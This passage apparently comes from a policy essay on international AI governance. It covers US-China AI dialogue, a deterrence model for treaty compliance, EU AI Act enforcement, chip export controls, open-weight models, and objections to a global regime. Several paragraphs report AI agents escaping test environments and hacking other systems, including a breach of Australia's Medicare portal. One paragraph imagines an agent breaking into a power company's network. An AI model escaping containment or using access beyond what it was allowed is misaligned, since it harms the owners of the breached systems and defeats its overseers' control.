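| Manchester Compact | Proposed by Britain | Human oversight, disclosure and independent checks | Not yet agreed |
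| Guterres's framework | Proposed by the Secretary-General | Risk management with independent oversight | Not yet agreed |

### Talks between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two main rivals, talk to each other about AI. Their negotiators discussed it alongside trade in September, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. Xi then visited the White House on 24 September. The two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents.

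ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical except that the American one refers to "Super Intelligence", Trump's name for AI in general, and the Chinese one to "AI". Yet CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the White House had said the leaders agreed on Trump's term. The difference in wording hardly matters for a dialogue, but it would matter a great deal in a treaty, where the definition decides which models the rules cover.

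An incident channel could still prevent a crisis. If an American company's AI agent escaped a test and broke into a Chinese power company's network, officials in Beijing might mistake it for a government attack. An American official could use the channel to explain what had happened, but only if someone in Beijing answered. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

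Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. He also warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen nine days later, Trump said he and Xi had agreed that it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails". They "didn't get into the definition" of minimum, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

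Trump supported minimum guardrails on the same day he spoke against robust regulation. The two positions are compatible if by guardrails he means alerts and shared test methods, but they leave little room for an agency that inspects American data centres. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expects Trump and Xi to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

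Xi has been more favourable to safeguards in public. At the White House, he urged that AI stay "under human control", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), and he repeated the point in Shenzhen. Such statements commit China to little, and a general slowdown would help whichever country was behind. Xi may still be sincere, since a government that tries to control so much of public life has its own reasons to fear a system it can't control. A better test would be to ask China for a substantial concession, such as advance notice of each large training run. For now, each country sees the other as the problem, according to the full title of PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026).

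China would also have reason to doubt that an American promise would last. A US treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. In 1996 the United States signed a treaty banning nuclear tests, but the Senate rejected it in 1999. A president can make a less formal agreement without the Senate, and a later president can abandon it, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal in 2018.

### When does keeping an agreement pay?

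Suppose a government could gain *G* by cheating without detection, and would lose *L* if other countries caught and punished it. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating is worth on average:

(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L*

If keeping the agreement counts as zero, compliance pays once *p* reaches *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*).

For example, suppose a secret training run is worth $90 billion to a country. If sanctions would cost the country $270 billion, a 25% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If sanctions would cost only $10 billion, the chance of detection has to be 90%. A small country that depends on imported chips is closer to the first case, and the United States and China are probably closer to the second.

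Several weak detection methods can be useful in combination. If satellites have a 20% chance of exposing a secret project and insiders have a 10% chance, the project has a 72% chance (0.8 × 0.9) of escaping both, so the combined chance of detection is 28%. In the example with heavy sanctions, that would be enough to deter cheating, though the 20% chance from satellites alone would not. Reaching a 90% chance of detection would take 11 separate methods as good as the satellites.

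This sum assumes that the methods fail independently, but they may not. A state that can hide a project from satellites by putting it inside a military base can also watch the people who work there.

Detection also won't deter anyone unless punishment follows. If other countries punished only half of the violations they found, and cheaters kept their gains the rest of the time, the 25% in the first example would double to 50%. Governments often protect their allies. In 2017 investigators working for the UN and the chemical weapons organisation concluded that Syria's government had used sarin, a nerve agent, against a town. Russia then vetoed an extension of their mandate.

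Beliefs about *G* matter more than any of this. Suppose a country would gain 100 points from a safe and decisive lead in AI and lose 900 points if it lost control of its own system. If other countries detect the project, they stop it and impose sanctions that take away 30 points. The table shows how likely a leader would have to think detection is before giving up the project.

| Leader's estimate of the chance of losing control | Expected gain from an undetected project | Chance of detection needed |
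|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 77% |
| 5% | 50 | 63% |
| 9% | 10 | 25% |
| 10% | 0 | None |

The points are invented, but the pattern does not depend on the exact figures. A leader who shared Evan Hubinger's estimate of a risk above 10% would have no reason to cheat, even without inspectors, while one who completely trusted the country's engineers would cheat unless detection was likely. Convincing evidence about the danger could therefore improve compliance as much as better inspections would, and people inside AI companies hold much of that evidence.

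American officials talk as if *G* were enormous. In June, Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Taken literally, this would justify cheating at almost any risk of detection. But Bessent made the second remark two weeks before a summit, and politicians often exaggerate before negotiations.

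The formula also treats the other country's behaviour as fixed. In practice, a government that suspects its rival of cheating has more reason to cheat too, so inspections that find nothing still help by reducing suspicion.

### Europe's power over foreign developers

One large market can enforce rules on companies based elsewhere. The EU AI Act applies to any provider that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it trained the model. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*). A company with a turnover of €40 billion could face a fine of €1.2 billion, more than a thousand times the maximum penalty under SB 53.

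The Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, according to a 4 December Bloomberg report summarised by Reuters. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Euronews reported in October that the Commission was asking both companies how they test and contain their models.

The companies' best defence may be that the incidents happened during research, which the Act partly exempts. If the Commission defeats that defence, the effect will reach well beyond Europe, because a company cannot seal a test network in California for its European customers only. If the Commission loses, a developer could run dangerous tests on any unreleased model, and European law would do little about it.

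Italy showed in 2023 that even one country can change a company's behaviour. Its privacy regulator objected to how ChatGPT handled personal data, and OpenAI withdrew the service there, then restored it about four weeks later with clearer privacy information and new controls for users. Those changes were inexpensive, though. In 2024, Meta responded to European rules by withholding new models that could interpret images, which lost it some customers and left Europeans without the models.

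A market-access condition therefore works when compliance costs a company less than leaving. It works poorly if the rule would stop the company from building its next frontier model, and it cannot influence a military laboratory that sells nothing. The Commission also has no police powers in the United States. It can demand documents and access to a model, but if a company refuses, the Commission can only impose penalties and close the European market to that company.

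### Chip controls as leverage

The United States has leverage because American companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips. It has restricted their sale to China since 2022. Chinese companies got around the restrictions by renting computers with the same chips in other countries.

On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule against such arrangements. Overseas data centres that serve companies from countries including China, Russia and Iran must identify their end users, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026). Sellers also need additional licences to supply chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a high risk of diversion. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) describes the rule as an interim final rule, so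 the department may still revise it.

Smuggling remains a problem. Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believes people are smuggling computers with the company's chips, PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. He also said Nvidia had complied with export controls.

These export controls do not yet support an international regime, because the US uses them to stay ahead of China. It has not told China which safety rules to adopt in order to get more chips. When Trump decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful but older chip, he asked for a quarter of the revenue but did not ask for any limit on AI training. Belfield's proposed agreement would instead offer chips in return for regulation.

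The new rule could still be useful for such an agreement, because if data centres have to record who rents large numbers of chips, inspectors could later start from those records. But the leverage will not last indefinitely. Each restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, and a country that makes its own chips has less to lose from a ban. Offering China chips in exchange for regulation may never work, but it would probably work better now than in ten years.

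The rule also shows how the two powers could put competing pressures on other countries. Indonesia joined China's new organisation in July and faced extra American licensing requirements in November. If a regime required it to choose between Chinese institutions and American chips, Indonesia might sign, but probably without enthusiasm.

### Relocation, open-weight models and retaliation

A strict regime could drive companies into countries that have not joined. But moving a frontier training run is much harder than moving profits to a tax haven, because it requires a large data centre, a lot of electricity and thousands of chips. If the chip-exporting countries stayed united, a non-member could not easily get the chips. Governments can also apply their laws to a company's conduct abroad, as the United States has done with foreign bribery since the 1970s. The risk of relocation will grow if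 developers learn to train capable models on fewer chips.

Open-weight models are harder to control because anyone with suitable computers can download the published weights and run a copy. In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people could still download the weights. A rule on open models has to take effect before publication, so it depends on the government of the country where the developer works, which for many of the best open models is China.

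A ban on publishing models would also take away the control that open models give their users. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records abroad, and no foreign government can switch the model off. Other countries have reason to worry about such a shutdown, since the White House forced two Anthropic models offline worldwide in June. A regime could reasonably restrict publication only for models that fail tests for serious dangers, though experts still consider such tests immature.

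US retaliation is the most immediate obstacle to European enforcement. After the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 over its advertising business, Trump threatened a trade investigation that could lead to tariffs. He might respond the same way to a large fine on OpenAI. European officials would then have to decide whether to enforce an AI rule at the risk of tariffs on exports such as cars.

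China can retaliate too, because it processes most of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. It announced broad export controls on rare earths in October 2025, shortly after the United States extended its own controls to more Chinese companies. Three weeks later both sides agreed to suspend their measures for a year. According to Seth, Bessent warned in June that the United States would respond to any attempt to "weaponise supply chains". The wider trade truce between the two countries expires on 10 January 2027.

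This makes AI rules easy to trade away. A president who wants China to buy more soybeans might ignore a suspicious data centre. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that farm trade is easier to advance than AI or chip controls, and that early results there could build trust. He may be right, but starting with trade also lets governments keep postponing AI rules. Governments could reduce the problem by agreeing on penalties in advance and imposing them together, since it is harder to retaliate against 30 countries than against one.

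### Objections to an international regime

Some critics fear the regime more than the technology. A body that decides who may train advanced AI would control access to enormous wealth and military strength. It might favour companies it has already approved, and a government could use the regime's inspectors to watch political opponents. If the same few states controlled both the regime and the best models, nobody else would be strong enough to remove them. A worldwide institution's mistakes are also usually harder to correct than a single company's.

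Supporters reply that power over AI is already concentrated in a few companies and two governments. The White House took two models offline worldwide without a treaty. An international body could at least publish its rules, give several members a vote, and have its powers expire on a set date unless governments renew them. This argument is good for a body that only audits national regulators, but much weaker for one that can ban research and authorise military strikes, because written limits may not hold once an institution has that much power.

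Regulation can also do serious harm by delaying benefits. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, so if more capable AI could bring forward an effective vaccine by one year, a needless pause of that length would lead to about as many deaths. Those deaths would be as real as deaths in an AI disaster, but nobody would blame the regulator for them. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths, mainly by replacing fuels that pollute the air. Regulation that made reactors slower and more expensive to build may therefore have caused deaths too.

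A regime can reduce this loss, but not eliminate it, by leaving existing models in use and exempting narrow systems for medicine, because some discoveries may need the models it delays. A delay is easy to defend if the chance of catastrophe is 10% and extra time would reduce it substantially, but hard to defend if the chance is one in a million. Supporters also have to show that governments would use the time to make AI safer.

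Opponents also argue that honest countries would stop while others cheated, and that a treaty would constrain democracies most because violations are easier to expose there. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme is a fair precedent for such cheating. If a single undetected project could give its owner a permanent advantage, discovering it a year later might be too late to prevent that.

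Whether governments would join depends on what the agreement requires. Countries risk little by sharing incident alerts or test methods, because a rival gains almost nothing by cheating on such commitments. They risk far more by giving up frontier training, and should do so only if they could detect a rival's secret project early enough to respond. Governments could start with the low-risk commitments and learn from them how the other side behaves. But a good record on incident alerts would not prove that a country would also keep a commitment it could gain $90 billion by breaking.

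In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan question the priorities behind such proposals. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence. They consider societal resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence.

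Resilience has the practical advantage that it does not depend on a rival's honesty, and a country can start building it immediately, without a treaty. A hospital with tested backups can recover from a cyberattack whether the AI model used in it came from California, Shenzhen or a criminal's own computer. Years of negotiation over a compute threshold may leave hospitals, power grids and vaccine production as vulnerable as before.

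Supporters of a regime can accept most of this and still want limits on development. Backups help with harms that people survive and can repair, but they would not protect anyone from a system that nobody could stop. Resilience also depends on warning. Services Australia could not repair its Medicare portal until it learned about the breach, nearly three months after OpenAI's agent got in. It could have learned sooner through incident-reporting rules or a protected insider.
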